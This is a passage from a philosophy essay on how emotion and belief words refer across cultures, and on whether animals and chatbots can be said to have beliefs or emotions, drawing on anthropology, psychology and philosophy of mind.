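He suggests starting with cases where both sides agree about what exists. A theory of reference would be a bad one if it implied that there were no bumblebees because people once held a mistaken theory of how they fly. One that was right about bees, black holes and witches would deserve some trust about whether beliefs exist. Michael Bishop replied that in all the easy cases we find out what exists without consulting a theory of reference, so it is not obvious that using one is the best way to settle the hard cases.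 Cohnitz answers that the hard cases are the ones our other methods don't clearly settle.

Easy cases can rule out some theories, such as those on which a single mistake leaves a word without a referent, or those on which every word for an imagined cause refers to the real one. But a tolerant descriptive theory, a mixed theory with a modest core and a careful causal-historical theory may all agree about bees and witches. They disagree most when people have been badly wrong about something that was really there. Scientists kept the word "electricity" but gave up "caloric", which suggests that we don't have a reliable list of correct answers for those cases.

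The bridge from reference to existence also needs care when a word changes its use. Bishop argued in 2003 that if "dephlogisticated air" sometimes referred to oxygen, as Kitcher thinks, the bridge implies that dephlogisticated air exists. Applying this reasoning to every abandoned theory would produce what Bishop calls a "metaphysical zoo". But the bridge holds only if the word has the same sense on both sides. A chemist who used the phrase for the gas in his jar was referring to oxygen, which exists, whereas we use it to mean air without phlogiston, which presupposes a substance nobody believes in.

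The same care is needed when comparing words across languages. If the Ifaluk word *song* refers to something, then *song* exists, in the islanders' sense of the word. This does not establish whether the islanders feel anger unless someone also shows that *song* and "anger" refer to the same state.

### Doing without an answer

Mallon and Stich propose setting aside the dispute about how emotion words refer. They think nobody knows which theory of reference is correct for these words, and that the question may not be clear enough to have an answer. They argue that social constructionists, who consider emotions local, and evolutionary psychologists, who consider them universal, do not need to resolve this question.

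One reason for the sceptical view is that neither side's research depends on a theory of reference. The thick-description argument assumes nothing about psychological mechanisms, and evolutionary psychologists already accept that what frightens or angers people, and how they respond, varies between cultures. Each side can therefore use the other's findings.

Each side can also make its claim by inventing a technical term. Suppose the thick-description view is correct, so that fear as English speakers understand it does not occur everywhere. Evolutionary psychologists can introduce "core-fear" for all the emotions around the world that depend on the same innate mechanism as English speakers' fear, and claim that core-fear is universal. Mallon and Stich say this is all that evolutionary psychologists ever wanted to claim. If the thick-description view is wrong, constructionists could coin a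 term for fear together with its American causes and effects, and say that this combination is local.

The proposal works well for researchers comparing findings, but it is less helpful to people who have to use the ordinary words. A doctor on Ifaluk may ask through an interpreter whether a patient has been angry lately. The interpreter can't use "core-anger", because the patient has no such word, and if she says *song* she is also asking whether somebody has wronged the patient. Even if she explains the difference at length, she has to decide which of the patient's answers to translate as "angry".

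More is lost if we treat belief in the same way. Lycan and the eliminativists could agree to call K "core-belief" and describe exactly what it does. Psychologists might need nothing else. But eliminativists also claim that ordinary statements about belief, such as "She thinks someone is there", are never true, and setting the dispute aside leaves that claim undecided. People could still make such statements and use them to predict behaviour, but a witness who swears that she believed the gun was empty wants to say something true.

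A technical term also needs a referent. Mallon and Stich explain "core-fear" by pointing to the mechanism that underlies fear in people like themselves. If several mechanisms contribute to fear, the qua problem recurs, because the explanation doesn't determine which one they mean. If psychologists are badly wrong about the mechanism, they will have to choose between saying that core-fear never existed and saying that they had misdescribed it. They could avoid this choice by using a Ramsey sentence instead of a name, but that sentence could still be false if it describes the mechanism too inaccurately.

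Some disagreements about emotions remain even when the dispute about words is set aside. Some constructionists may doubt that one innate mechanism underlies fear or anger in every culture. Using Mallon and Stich's new vocabulary, they could state that doubt clearly as the claim that there is no core-fear. Only evidence about people's bodies, brains and behaviour could show whether they are right.

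## Whether one state lies behind the different folk theories

The imaginary coast villagers who blamed *oru* on a spirit from the sea resemble people the anthropologist Robert Levy found in Tahiti, who understood experiences such as grief as possession by departed spirits, a case Hoemann et al. recall. Levy suggested that sadness was unknown there. A causal-historical theorist could answer that Tahitians do get sad and merely have a false theory of sadness, but a theory of reference can't establish that. In the imaginary case, state S was present in both villages by stipulation. Psychologists disagree about whether Tahitians and Americans actually get into the same state, and that question belongs to their field.

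### An inherited mechanism with local triggers

Mallon and Stich trace the case for shared emotions back to Charles Darwin, who showed English people photographs of faces and found that they could identify the emotions fairly reliably. For other cultures he relied on reports from missionaries and traders, and some of the questions he sent them were leading. In the late 1960s and early 1970s, Paul Ekman, Wallace Friesen and others tried the method outside the West, most famously with Fore speakers in Papua New Guinea who had rarely if ever seen a Western face. The Fore heard emotional stories and matched each one to a photograph. They also made the faces they would make if the events had happened to them, and American students who watched videotapes of them did about as well at matching the faces to the intended emotions.

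Ekman explained these results with affect programs. An affect program is a package of responses, including a facial expression, that all normal humans inherit and that unfolds largely automatically. He proposed that an inherited appraisal mechanism starts the program when a suitable occasion arises. Richard Lazarus described these occasions abstractly. The occasion for anger is "a demeaning offense against me and mine", and the occasion for sadness is an irrevocable loss. Lazarus thought that the link between occasion and emotion is innate, but that people need local knowledge to tell what counts as a demeaning offence.

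Culture also affects what happens after the program starts. When Japanese participants watched unpleasant films with an authority figure in the room, their faces began to show a negative emotion, which they then covered with a polite smile. They did not do this when alone, and Americans did not do it at all. Ekman concluded that each culture has display rules, which can override an expression once it has begun.

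Robert Levenson combined these ideas in his biocultural model. Local beliefs and values determine which events count as offences, losses or dangers. An inherited mechanism then produces the emotion, and local rules shape what people show and do. On this model, a chief on Ifaluk who hears of a broken taboo and an American who sees a burning flag could be in the same state. If they are, that state can be the shared referent that the causal-historical theory requires.

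The model is hard to test because it allows for differences in what provokes an emotion and in how people behave once they have it, so neither difference is evidence against a shared mechanism. The evidence has to come from the mechanism's own effects on the face, the body and the brain.

### Faces, bodies and brains

Much of the evidence about faces comes from experiments like Ekman's. Barrett and Theriault (2025), in *What's Real?*, describe a meta-analysis of about 100 of them, with 22,000 participants from 20 countries. People labelled photographs of posed scowls as anger more often than chance would predict. Chance is a low bar, since someone guessing among six labels will be right one time in six. Barrett and Theriault also point out that most of the experiments used the same method, so people may agree only under the conditions that method creates. And the experiments tested how people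 label a scowl, not whether angry people scowl.

Alan Cowen and colleagues (2021) studied faces outside the laboratory, using machine learning to classify facial expressions in 6 million YouTube videos from 144 countries. They found 16 patterns of facial movement around the world. These patterns occurred in similar situations, such as weddings or sports competitions, up to 70 percent of the time. This is better evidence than posed photographs, though it connects faces with situations and not directly with what people felt.

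In another experiment, researchers recorded the faces of Japanese speakers and English speakers as they watched emotional videos, then tried to predict what one group said it felt from the other group's facial movements. At first, English speakers' faces predicted almost none of the variation in Japanese speakers' reports, and Japanese speakers' faces predicted 29 percent of the variation in English speakers' reports. After the researchers adjusted for how intensely each group expressed itself, the figures rose to 45 and 37 percent. An advocate of display rules can reasonably say that the adjustment uncovered a shared reaction, but more than half of the variation remained unexplained in both directions.

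Evidence from the body is less favourable to affect programs. Ekman, Levenson and Friesen reported in 1983 that some emotions come with characteristic changes in the autonomic nervous system, which controls heart rate and sweating. But when Siegel and colleagues (2018) pooled 202 laboratory studies of such changes, they found no pattern that clearly distinguished one emotion from another.

Brain scans have been similarly disappointing. Within a single study, a program can learn to tell from the scans which emotion a participant is having, but the pattern it relies on usually does not reappear in the next study. Programs that sort scans without being told which emotions to look for do not recover the familiar categories. Even a successful classification would be little evidence that humans evolved a brain circuit for each emotion, because the same technique can distinguish brain activity related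 to boats from activity related to other vehicles, and humans did not evolve a circuit for boats.

These failures weaken the claim that each English emotion word corresponds to a distinct biological state, but they do not rule out a shared mechanism. Scanners may be too crude to detect one, and people in a scanner are seldom very angry.

### Emotions as learned categories

Psychological constructionists expected these failures. In their view, people inherit ways of regulating their bodies, some general feelings of pleasure, displeasure and arousal, and behaviours such as freezing, fleeing and attacking, but learn from their communities how to group these into anger, fear and shame. Barrett and Theriault explain that, for a constructionist, "anger" names a varied population of episodes, whereas Ekman's tradition takes it to name a biological type whose instances are much alike.

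The thick-description view also implies that emotions vary with culture, but it is compatible with all human anger having a single inherited mechanism behind it, which constructionists deny.

Joshua Jackson and colleagues (2019), in *Emotion semantics show both cultural variation and universal structure*, compared 24 emotion concepts across 2,474 languages. They looked for cases in which a language uses one word for two concepts. Persian, for example, has a word that covers both grief and regret. If many related languages use one word for two emotions, their speakers probably think of the two as similar. The researchers used these overlaps to map which emotions are close in meaning in each language family.

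The maps differed considerably from family to family, but all of them separated pleasant emotions from unpleasant ones, and agitated states from calm ones. Only 22 percent of the languages had a word roughly equivalent to "fear", and only 13 percent had one for "surprise", though these figures are probably too low because dictionaries of small languages are incomplete.

This is strong evidence that folk theories differ, but a causal-historical theorist already accepts that they do. One language can group whales with fish and another can group them with seals, though the whales are the same. The features common to all the maps are more useful, because they may point to something that speakers everywhere are responding to. But anger and fear both involve displeasure with agitation, so that combination can't distinguish them.

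Interviews show more of what people think an emotion involves. In 2016, Hoemann et al. asked Hadza adults in Tanzania to describe something recent that had felt pleasant or unpleasant, without suggesting any particular emotion. They compared the answers with older interviews from North Carolina. A Hadza man who had met an elephant described heat, pain in his chest and rapid breathing. A man in North Carolina said a security guard had questioned his qualifications for electrical work, and described how the remark bothered him and why he didn't deserve it. Hadza participants talked mostly about actions, bodily sensations, immediate needs and other people, while the Americans talked about thoughts, feelings and their own histories.

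When the interviewers also asked the Hadza about a time they had felt even better or worse, most said there had been none. For example, a man who had found honey the day before said he had never felt better than when he found it. Hoemann et al. infer that the Hadza group emotional events by situation, so escaping from an elephant belongs with other escapes from dangerous animals rather than with all occasions for fear.

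The comparison is uneven, because the North Carolina interviewers asked about feeling valued, offended or humiliated, which prompts people to talk about themselves. Hoemann et al. say they studied how people understand emotion, not what emotion is, and leave it open whether Hadza experiences differ from American ones. They suggest that the Hadza may experience danger more as a property of the elephant than as fear in themselves. But one man who hid from elephants said he was very scared and his eyes were wide open, which an English speaker would easily recognise as fear.

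### When the state turns out to be several

The philosopher Paul Griffiths accepted that affect programs exist, but denied that they explain everything people call an emotion. In *What Emotions Really Are* (1997), he argued that affect programs account for brief, automatic episodes of emotions such as fear, anger and disgust. Guilt, envy and jealousy can last for months and affect a person's long-term plans, so he thought they needed a different explanation. In a third group of cases, he argued, people act out a role that their culture provides without recognising that they are doing so.

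Griffiths concluded that "emotion" does not name a single kind. He compared it to "superlunary", an old term for everything beyond the moon's orbit. Superlunary objects exist, but they have nothing important in common that other objects lack, so there can be no useful science of them as a group.

Griffiths reached this conclusion using a causal approach to reference. He criticised philosophers who tried to discover the nature of emotions by analysing what people mean by emotion words. If these words name whatever lies behind familiar examples, scientists may find that a single word covers several different things. The causal-historical theory can therefore give us reason to split a folk category, as well as reason to keep one when the folk theory about it is wrong.

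The same could happen to "anger". A driver who shouts when someone cuts in front of her may be in a ten-second state that she shares with a furious toddler. Her brother may have been angry with their father for twenty years, including while he was asleep. English speakers have always used "angry" for both. If the driver's outburst comes from an affect program and her brother's resentment does not, then "anger", like "jade", covers two kinds, and another community's word might cover both or only one. A search for a universal signature of anger across both kinds would probably fail, even if the driver's kind had one.

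### Belief and the verbs for it

Belief has no characteristic facial expression, so researchers cannot use photographs to repeat the Fore experiment for belief. They have looked instead at the words people use for belief and at how people explain one another's behavior.

Rodney Needham had found that translators used verbs with very different meanings for "believe". In *To Believe Is Not to Think* (2021), Neil Van Leeuwen, Kara Weisman and Tanya Luhrmann found a more consistent pattern. They asked people in the United States, Ghana, Thailand, China and Vanuatu to complete sentences with a verb like "think" or a verb like "believe". In all five places, people tended to use one verb for religious beliefs and the other for everyday matters of fact. Their choice of verb changed with the context even when the content of the belief stayed the same.

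This suggests that people in different cultures draw a similar distinction, and perhaps that religious belief is a different attitude from a person's belief about where her keys are. If so, the philosopher's word "belief" covers two kinds of state, and Needham was wrong about only one of them. His doubts about a universal capacity for belief in God would not extend to the belief of the hunter who goes back for his knife. But the choice of verb may reflect how confident or committed a speaker wants to sound. English speakers also say "I believe" when they are unsure, as in "I believe the bank closes at five", and this doesn't show that opinions about banks are a special kind of mental state.

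People also differ in how much they explain one another's behavior by inner states. Hoemann et al. cite earlier research in which Hadza participants were less likely to consider an offender's intentions when assigning punishment. Annemarie Kalis reviews anthropological work on this subject in *Unreal Beliefs* (2025), a special issue of *Studia Semiotyczne* on Krzysztof Posłajko's book of the same name. She argues that people in many communities understand one another with hardly any reference to inner mental states.

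Kalis also doubts that Western common sense has much of a theory about such states. Someone who says "Mary quit smoking because she believes it is bad for her health" is explaining what Mary did, not making a claim about an item stored in Mary's head, and would probably accept a paraphrase that mentioned no such item. If Kalis is right, part of the apparent conflict between folk theories arises because philosophers have attributed a detailed account of the mind to people who never held one. Two communities that both assume little about what belief is are more likely to be talking about the same thing.

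### Can beliefs exist without being real?

In *Unreal Beliefs* (2024), Posłajko defends the view that beliefs exist but are not real. He holds that they exist in the same undemanding sense as chairs, because we often speak truly when we say that somebody believes something. But he reserves "real" for what David Lewis called natural properties. Roughly, these figure in causal explanations, make the things that have them objectively similar, and are connected to more basic properties. Posłajko argues that belief meets none of these conditions.

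Posłajko illustrates how people who share a belief can fail to be similar with the example of two people who believe that John F. Kennedy went to Harvard. One is an academic who studies American presidents, and the other is a distracted student with no interest in politics who happens to remember the fact. They would say and do different things, their underlying cognitive states are probably different, and nothing suggests that they feel the same. Something makes it true that each has the belief, but Posłajko thinks it need not be anything deep that they share.

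Horowitz replies that we may be describing two different beliefs in the same words because we seldom need to be more precise. The academic's belief may be about the president who held office from 1961 until his assassination, and the student's about someone called JFK. In that case, we shouldn't expect their states to match. If they do have the same belief, it contributes in the same way to what each would do, and any differences in their behaviour come from their other beliefs. That shared contribution probably has a source that is similar in how it works, though perhaps not in its physical make-up.

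The second half of this reply assumes that similar function is enough. A pendulum clock and a quartz clock have little in common inside, though both keep time. Horowitz points out that if physical variety made a category unreal, many categories in biology and computing would be unreal too, and belief would be no worse off. This seems right, and it suits a causal-historical theory on which "belief" can name a functional kind, as "heart" does. But it won't satisfy anyone who thinks that neither beliefs nor clocks are a natural kind.

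Posłajko's argument about causes resembles Putnam's Twin Earth. Suppose fake scientific evidence leads a man to replace one belief with another, and he acts on the new one. His double on another world goes through the same internal changes and acts the same way. But the double learned his concepts in different circumstances, so his beliefs have different contents. The fake evidence could change only the men's present internal states, since it could not change how they had acquired their concepts. Posłajko concludes that the men's actions were caused by their internal states and not by their beliefs, which depend partly on the past.

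Horowitz thinks this is a choice of words. We can say that a belief is an internal state plus some history, in which case only part of it causes action. Or we can say that the belief is just the internal state, and history helps to determine which belief it is. Similarly, the fact that the sun caused a burn adds nothing to the pain, but few people would infer that sunburns don't hurt. If we describe belief in the same way, the word "belief" could have referred to an internal state that was active when people learned the word.

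Horowitz's own view creates a more unusual problem for reference, because he holds that the internal states are real and have the logical structure we ascribe to them, but are not about anything. People would then be wrong about the feature that makes belief an intentional state. "Belief" could still name these states on a causal-historical theory, but not on a mixed theory whose core description of belief includes being about something. It is hard to think of a better candidate for the core.

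Other critics question Posłajko's standard for natural kinds. In Studia Semiotyczne, Tadeusz Zawidzki adopts a more liberal account on which a natural kind is a cluster of properties that some mechanism holds together. He suggests that natural selection might hold the properties of belief together, or that communities might do so by training their members to live up to what they say. Witold Hensel replies that any such liberal standard admits too much. Posłajko gives the choleric personality, from the old theory of the four humours, as an example of an arbitrary category. Hensel notes that this category supported useful predictions in medicine for more than a thousand years, so choleric people may form a natural kind if successful generalisations are enough for one.

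Posłajko also thinks common sense is mistaken, because it treats beliefs as inner causes of behaviour. Nearly all of his critics in the special issue think he overstates what common sense is committed to. In his response he defends the claim but admits that evidence could refute it. He also admits that he is partly motivated by a wish to preserve Paul Churchland's idea that something important is wrong with how we normally think about our minds.

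### If folk theories help to make the state

In *Why dispositionalism needs interpretivism*, Curry (2023) agrees with Posłajko that belief is not a natural kind that exists independently of interpreters. He thinks that someone believes the world is a certain way if her dispositions to act, react, think and feel fit somebody's model of a person who takes it to be that way. Without such a model, there would be no reason to group these particular dispositions together and call them a belief.

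Curry contrasts "belief" with "fructose", a word people attached to a sugar that was already there. In his view, people who talk about belief do more than attach a word, because their shared way of interpreting one another is what unites a varied set of dispositions into one thing. He compares a belief to the nutritiousness of a peach. If no animal could digest the peach, it would contain the same chemicals but would not be nutritious.

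If Curry is right, the causal-historical theory cannot treat folk theories as mere opinions about a state that exists independently of them. If the Hadza and North Carolinians use different models to interpret people, each model may pick out a different set of dispositions in the same person, and neither set would be the true referent that the other community had misdescribed. Curry accepts something like this within a single community, where a parishioner might believe one thing in relation to the priest and another in relation to the deacon. Belief would then be more like a wink, which depends on a community's practices, than like a whale, which is the same animal whatever people think it is. The likeness to a wink is incomplete, though, because different models might still pick out nearly the same dispositions. Anyone predicting whether a hunter will go back for his knife has to consider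 much the same facts about him.

Curry's view also implies that beliefs could not exist without interpreters, which is harder to accept than the parallel claim about winks. People presumably took in their surroundings and acted on what they took in before anyone had a model of how others do this, and it is natural to say that they had beliefs. Curry can say that they had dispositions that a later model counts as belief, but he has to explain why this doesn't show that they already had beliefs.

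### What each finding would imply

The table shows what two communities' words would refer to on the causal-historical view, depending on what researchers found in the situations where people learned and used those words.

| Finding | What the words refer to | Do the communities share a referent? |
|---|---|---|
| The same kind of state in both communities | That state | Yes, however much their theories differ |
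| The same two kinds, mixed together in both | Both kinds, as with "jade" | Yes, but it isn't a single state |
| One kind in the first community and a different kind in the second | A different state in each | No, even if their theories are identical |
| No underlying kind in either | Whatever has enough of the familiar outward features | Only if both go by similar features |

If grief in Tahiti and grief in America come from the same inherited mechanism, a Tahitian who speaks of possession by a spirit may be referring to what an American calls sadness. If constructionists are right, no mechanism unites the two, and whether the Tahitian and the American refer to the same state depends on whether their communities respond to the same features, such as weeping after a death. Someone who counts possession by a spirit as one of those features will say that the communities respond to different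 features, so reference would then depend on description.

Belief is most plausibly a single functional kind or a few related ones. Hardly anyone in the debate denies that people have internal states that help cause what they do, and Posłajko doesn't either. The main disagreements are over how much those states have in common and whether they should be called "beliefs". So when a Penan speaker and an English speaker discuss where the hunter thinks his knife is, they are probably referring to the same kind of state, but this is less clear when they discuss faith.

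The qua problem also remains, because states can be similar at one level of detail and different at another. If all agitated, unpleasant states count as one kind, every community has a word for some of them, but then anger and fear are the same state. If only states with the same pattern of brain activity count, two episodes of anger in one person may be different states. "Anger" presumably refers to something in between. To find out which level speakers had in mind, a causal-historical theorist has to look at which differences mattered to them when they used the word, and what they say about anger is part of the evidence.

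## What follows for animals and AI systems

People learn the words "belief" and "anger" mainly from talk about other people, but also apply them to dogs and, more recently, chatbots. On a descriptive theory, a dog is angry if it is in a state that fits enough of the description of anger. On the causal-historical theory, the dog is angry if it is in the same kind of state that was present when people learned and used the word. A creature can meet one of these conditions without meeting the other, and David Lewis invented the best-known examples.

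### A madman and a Martian

In *Mad Pain and Martian Pain* (1980), Lewis imagined a man whose pain has strange causes and effects. Moderate exercise on an empty stomach causes it. It turns his mind to mathematics and makes him cross his legs and snap his fingers, and he has no desire to get rid of it. Lewis also imagined a Martian who reacts to injury as people do but has no neurons. Pinching his skin inflates small cavities in his feet, which makes him groan and try to get away. Lewis thought that both are in pain and that a good theory should allow for this.

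Alward (2004) explains in *Mad, Martian, but not Mad Martian Pain* that neither main theory could count both the madman and the Martian as being in pain. Functionalists held that to be in pain is to be in a state that occupies the pain role, which rules out the madman. Identity theorists held that pain is the activation of C-fibres, which rules out the Martian.

Lewis solved this by applying his definition of pain separately to each population, so that pain is whatever physical state fills pain's role in that population, as Closer to Truth's *Lewis's Analytic Functionalism and Causal-Role Identity Theory* explains. In humans, that state is the activation of C-fibres, so the madman is in pain when his C-fibres are active, even though their activity has unusual effects in him. In Martians, it is the inflation of cavities, so the Martian is in pain too. The theory is still descriptive, but an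 individual can be in a mental state that doesn't fit its description in him, as long as it does in most of his kind.

The answer then depends on which population we choose. Lewis preferred a population that includes us, because "pain" is our word. He also preferred one that the individual belongs to and is typical of, and that forms a natural group, such as a species. These preferences can conflict. If a creature is mad, alien and the only one of its kind, its state doesn't occupy the pain role in any suitable population, and Lewis accepted that his theory could not count it as being in pain. *Is Lewis's Mixed Theory Mixed Up?* (2012) defends the theory partly by arguing that it can explain why it is sometimes indeterminate whether something is in pain.

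Lewis also asked how someone who knew all the physical facts about a man named Karl could work out what Karl believes and wants. Lewis (1983), in *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"*, wrote that this would be the right question only if Karl were unique. If Karl is human, it also matters what such inner states normally do in humans. This idea is hard to apply to a computer program. The relevant population could be all copies of the program, all programs with the same design, or everything that can hold a conversation, and none of these is a natural group in the way a species is.

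### A robot and a vole

Two invented cases show how the theories of reference differ over belief. Suppose common sense is right about people, and neuroscientists find a kind of neural state, M, that fits all ten platitudes about belief.

A hospital robot that delivers medicines stores what its cameras detect as entries in a database, and these entries guide where it goes and what it tells the nurses. The robot draws conclusions from them, can lose one and keep the rest, and can report which ones it has, but it cannot say why it has them. The entries therefore fit every platitude except the tenth and score 28 out of 30, though nothing in the robot physically resembles M.

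An imaginary species of vole does have M. When a vole sees seeds under a bush, it goes into a state of this kind, which can be right or wrong about the seeds and persists while the vole sleeps. But M's only effect in these voles is to start the stomach working, and they find food by wandering about. In these voles, M fits the platitudes about seeing, about truth, and about beliefs that someone holds while not thinking of them, so it scores 11 out of 30.

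| View | Does the robot have beliefs? | Does the vole? |
|---|---|---|
| Thick, tolerant or thin description | Yes | No |
| Causal-historical, if "belief" names a neural kind | No | Yes |
| Causal-historical, if "belief" names a functional kind | Yes | No |
| Causal-descriptive, with the modest core | Only if the kind is functional | Only if the kind is neural and some beliefs need not fit the core |

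The last row depends on how people use the modest core, which mentions guiding action. They might need it only to pick out M from the other causes of human behaviour. "Belief" could then apply to every instance of M, as "tiger" applies even to a tiger without stripes. In that case, the vole would have beliefs that do not guide its actions. But if every belief has to fit the core, the vole has none.

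Lewis would probably not treat the vole like the madman. On his theory, a man whose M affected only his stomach would still have beliefs, because M guides action in most humans. But M never guides action in voles, so it does not play the role of belief in their species.

I suspect most people would sooner attribute beliefs to the robot than to the vole, which would suggest that they care more about what a belief does than what it is made of. They might judge anger differently, since a toddler who screams and can't say why seems angrier than a machine that prints a well-worded complaint.

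### How widely to draw the kind

Ned Block called a theory of mental states chauvinist if it denies them to things that have them, and liberal if it ascribes them to things that lack them. In *Troubles with Functionalism* (1978), he argued that theories that define mental states by their causes and effects have difficulty avoiding both mistakes.

If platitudes supply the definition, it may count too many systems as having minds. Block imagined giving a billion people in China two-way radios, with each person doing the job of one neuron. Together they control an artificial body, which for an hour behaves just as a person would. Block doubted that this system would have a mind, though he worried more about whether it would feel anything than about whether it would have beliefs. If scientific psychology supplies the definition instead, it will include details of human memory and reasoning that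 the platitudes leave out. Martians who remember and reason differently would then have no beliefs, however sensibly they behaved.

The same difficulty affects how we describe a mind's inputs and outputs. If pain has to make a creature move its limbs, a snake can't be in pain. But if any inputs and outputs will do, someone could give a country's economy beliefs by arranging its flows of money in the right pattern.

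In *Deflating Deflationism*, Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025) call the question of how much detail to include in an account of a mental state the specificity problem. People usually feel uncomfortable when evidence contradicts what they believe. On a detailed account of belief, such as Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum's, this discomfort is part of what belief is, so a system that changed its mind calmly might have no beliefs. On a very broad account, such as Daniel Dennett's, even a chess computer might have beliefs. Studying more people would not show which account is right, because a feature can be present in every human belief without being essential to belief.

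How people use a mental-state word is some evidence of what it refers to. Children learn "angry" from the neighbour's dog as well as from their brothers. If dogs were often among the samples people used to ground the word, it probably doesn't name a kind of state that only humans have. But sailors also call the sea angry, and nobody thinks the sea is one of the samples, so we can use this evidence only if we know which uses of the word are literal.

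Biologists write that fruit flies decide, that neurons prefer certain stimuli, and that bacteria communicate. In *Pieces of Mind* (2018), Carrie Figdor argues that biologists use these words literally and that the words refer to the same things as when we apply them to people. Some philosophers consider such statements nonsense or metaphor, and others think the words have a separate technical meaning.

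Figdor's evidence includes mathematical models that fit both humans and much simpler systems. In the drift-diffusion model of decisions, noisy evidence for two options accumulates until the total for one of them reaches a threshold. The model therefore predicts that harder choices take longer and go wrong more often. Psychologists developed it for people, but it also fits the choices fruit flies make between two strengths of a smell. Figdor concludes that research has shown that "decide" applies more widely than people thought, so we should no longer judge every other case by the standard of human deliberation.

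This is a reasonable way to extend a kind term, and it suits the causal-historical theory, on which scientists can discover how far a kind extends. A thick description would rule it out, since flies do not worry about their choices or regret them. But a shared equation is not always enough. The same equation describes a weight bouncing on a spring and a current oscillating in a circuit, yet the current is not a weight. Figdor also needs "evidence" to mean the same thing for flies as for us, which is nearly as disputable as whether flies decide. And even if flies do decide, they might have no beliefs, because "believe" may name a narrower kind than "decide" does.

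### What does Fido believe?

Deciding how broad the category of belief is does not settle what a particular animal believes. Stich (1979), in *Do Animals Have Beliefs?*, thought the difficulty of specifying what animals believe made it impossible to say definitely whether they have beliefs at all.

He begins with the case for attributing beliefs and desires to animals. We explain people's behaviour by beliefs and desires that interact with perception and with one another, and we can explain a dog's behaviour the same way. Fido wants food, sees his master put a bone in the dish, and goes to the dish. Fido may also infer that scratching at the door will get him to a bone, because his master opens the door when he scratches. Humans and dogs behave similarly and share ancestors, so it would be surprising if such explanations were true of humans but not of dogs.

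The case against depends on what we can say Fido believes. Suppose he watches his master bury a meaty bone in the yard and then digs at that spot. It seems natural to say he believes there is a bone there, but he has no idea where bones come from or what they do in a body. He would ignore the collarbone of a blue whale and happily chew a plastic bone covered in flavoured soya. If a person were this ignorant about bones, and nobody could teach them better, we would not say they had beliefs about bones. The same argument applies to yards and burying.

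David Armstrong had replied that we use our own words to point to Fido's belief without giving its exact content, which animal psychologists might one day discover. Stich asks us to suppose that they find exactly which combinations of shape, hardness and chemistry make Fido respond to something as a bone. We still couldn't state what he believes. If we say "Fido believes there is a bone in front of him", we credit him with a concept he lacks, and if we list the chemicals instead, we credit him with knowing chemistry. On Stich's view, we can state what someone believes only if most of his related beliefs resemble ours, and research on dogs won't make their beliefs resemble ours.

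Fido therefore has states that work like beliefs but whose content we can't specify. If we call them beliefs, Stich thinks we must accept beliefs that are neither true nor false. If we don't, we may also have to deny beliefs to people whose view of the world is very different from ours, including scientists of the distant future. He concludes that the ordinary concept of belief does not settle the matter. In Papineau's terms, the requirement that a belief have content we can specify is one of the "perhaps" assumptions.

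Stich makes a good case that English can't capture exactly what Fido thinks, but it does not follow that Fido's state is neither true nor false. If Fido digs by the fence and what he is after is under the apple tree, he has made a mistake, whatever concept he has of it. On a theory like Ruth Millikan's, his concept could refer to bones because its function is to track them, even though he sometimes mistakes plastic for bone. And on a causal-historical theory of the word "belief", the assumption that we can always say what a believer believes may be another false platitude.

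In *'Belief' and Belief*, Marcus objects to applying the word "belief" to humans and animals in the same sense. If a real rat's tail were glued to a toy rat, the toy would not have a tail in the sense that a living rat does, because the tail would not be a working part of an animal. Similarly, Marcus thinks that adult humans' beliefs are part of a rational life, in which people understand that a false belief is a mistake and can examine and change what they believe. A dog's state would therefore not be a belief in the human sense, however closely its brain processing resembled ours.

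Marcus supports this with an example about doubt. One man stays back from a cliff because he is not sure the fence will hold, while another is sure of the fence but has an irrational fear of falling. He thinks this distinction doesn't apply to a dog that won't fetch its bone from a yard with a rottweiler in it, because a dog cannot notice that its evidence is weak. This claim needs more support than he gives it, since a dog that hesitated only after a brief look at the bone would be responding to something like weak evidence.

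Even if Marcus is right about doubt, the word "belief" may not have to name a different state in each case. On his comparison, belief, like a wink, depends on what surrounds it. But an adult and a two-year-old may both go to the cupboard because they saw someone put biscuits there, and we explain both actions in the same way. If the only reason to call the child's belief a different kind of state is that she can't yet reflect on it, the causal-historical theorist can reply that the adult has the same kind of state plus the ability to examine it.

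### Kelp and chatbots

Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on large language models, computer networks that learn from vast amounts of text to predict what comes next. They differ from Fido in almost the opposite way from how the vole does. They produce the kind of sentences from which we usually learn what someone believes, but share little of the machinery, upbringing or bodily life behind those sentences in people.

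Grzankowski and colleagues examine two strategies for denying that these models have minds. The first is to show that a model's success doesn't carry over to slightly different tasks. In an old riddle, a boy's father dies in a car crash and a surgeon says, "I can't operate – that boy is my son!" The intended answer is that the surgeon is his mother. Models sometimes gave this answer even to a version in which the mother died in the crash. On a descriptive theory, such failures matter because they show that the model does not fit platitudes about inference. But people make similar mistakes. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, many answer "two" without noticing that it was Noah's Ark. So an occasional lapse would not stop a model from fitting the description well enough.

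The other strategy explains a model's behaviour by how engineers trained it or how it works, for example by saying that it only predicts the next word. Grzankowski and colleagues reply that such an explanation need not compete with one in terms of belief, any more than a description of a person's neurons does. Predicting the next word of a logical argument may require working out what follows from the premises. This reply leaves open whether models have beliefs, but it shows that the claim that a model only predicts words is not by itself evidence that it lacks them.

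A model's history matters more to what its own states refer to than to whether our word "belief" refers to them. On the causal-historical theory, the word's reference depends on the history of the word, so a newly built machine could share a kind of state with us whatever its own past. But beliefs have to be about something, and some philosophers think that whether a machine's states are about anything depends on the machine's history. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, recount a thought experiment by Emily Bender and Alexander Koller. A clever octopus listens in on messages between two stranded people, learns to predict them, and eventually impersonates one of the two. It keeps up the conversation until a reply depends on connecting the words to circumstances it can't observe. Bender and Koller conclude that exposure to text alone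 does not give access to meaning.

Grzankowski and colleagues suggest that ordinary usage can help determine how broad a kind a mental-state term names. Their example is "plant". They think usage shows roughly how broad a kind the word names, even though speakers can be wrong about particular cases, such as kelp, which biologists discovered is not a plant. In their view, the word fits the green plants as a whole (Viridiplantae) better than either of the two narrower groups within them, Chlorophyta and Streptophyta, each of which would exclude many things that people call plants. Likewise, if people readily say that chatbots believe things, this is some evidence that "belief" names a kind broad enough to include states of chatbots, though scientific findings could still overturn that conclusion.

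The example is less helpful than it looks, because Streptophyta already includes every tree, fern, moss and grass. It mostly leaves out green algae, which many people would hesitate to call plants. Ordinary usage therefore rules out Chlorophyta as the referent of "plant" but does little to settle whether the word refers to Streptophyta or to the green plants as a whole. Usage of "belief" may similarly leave open whether the word refers to a narrower kind that excludes the states of chatbots or a broader kind that includes them.

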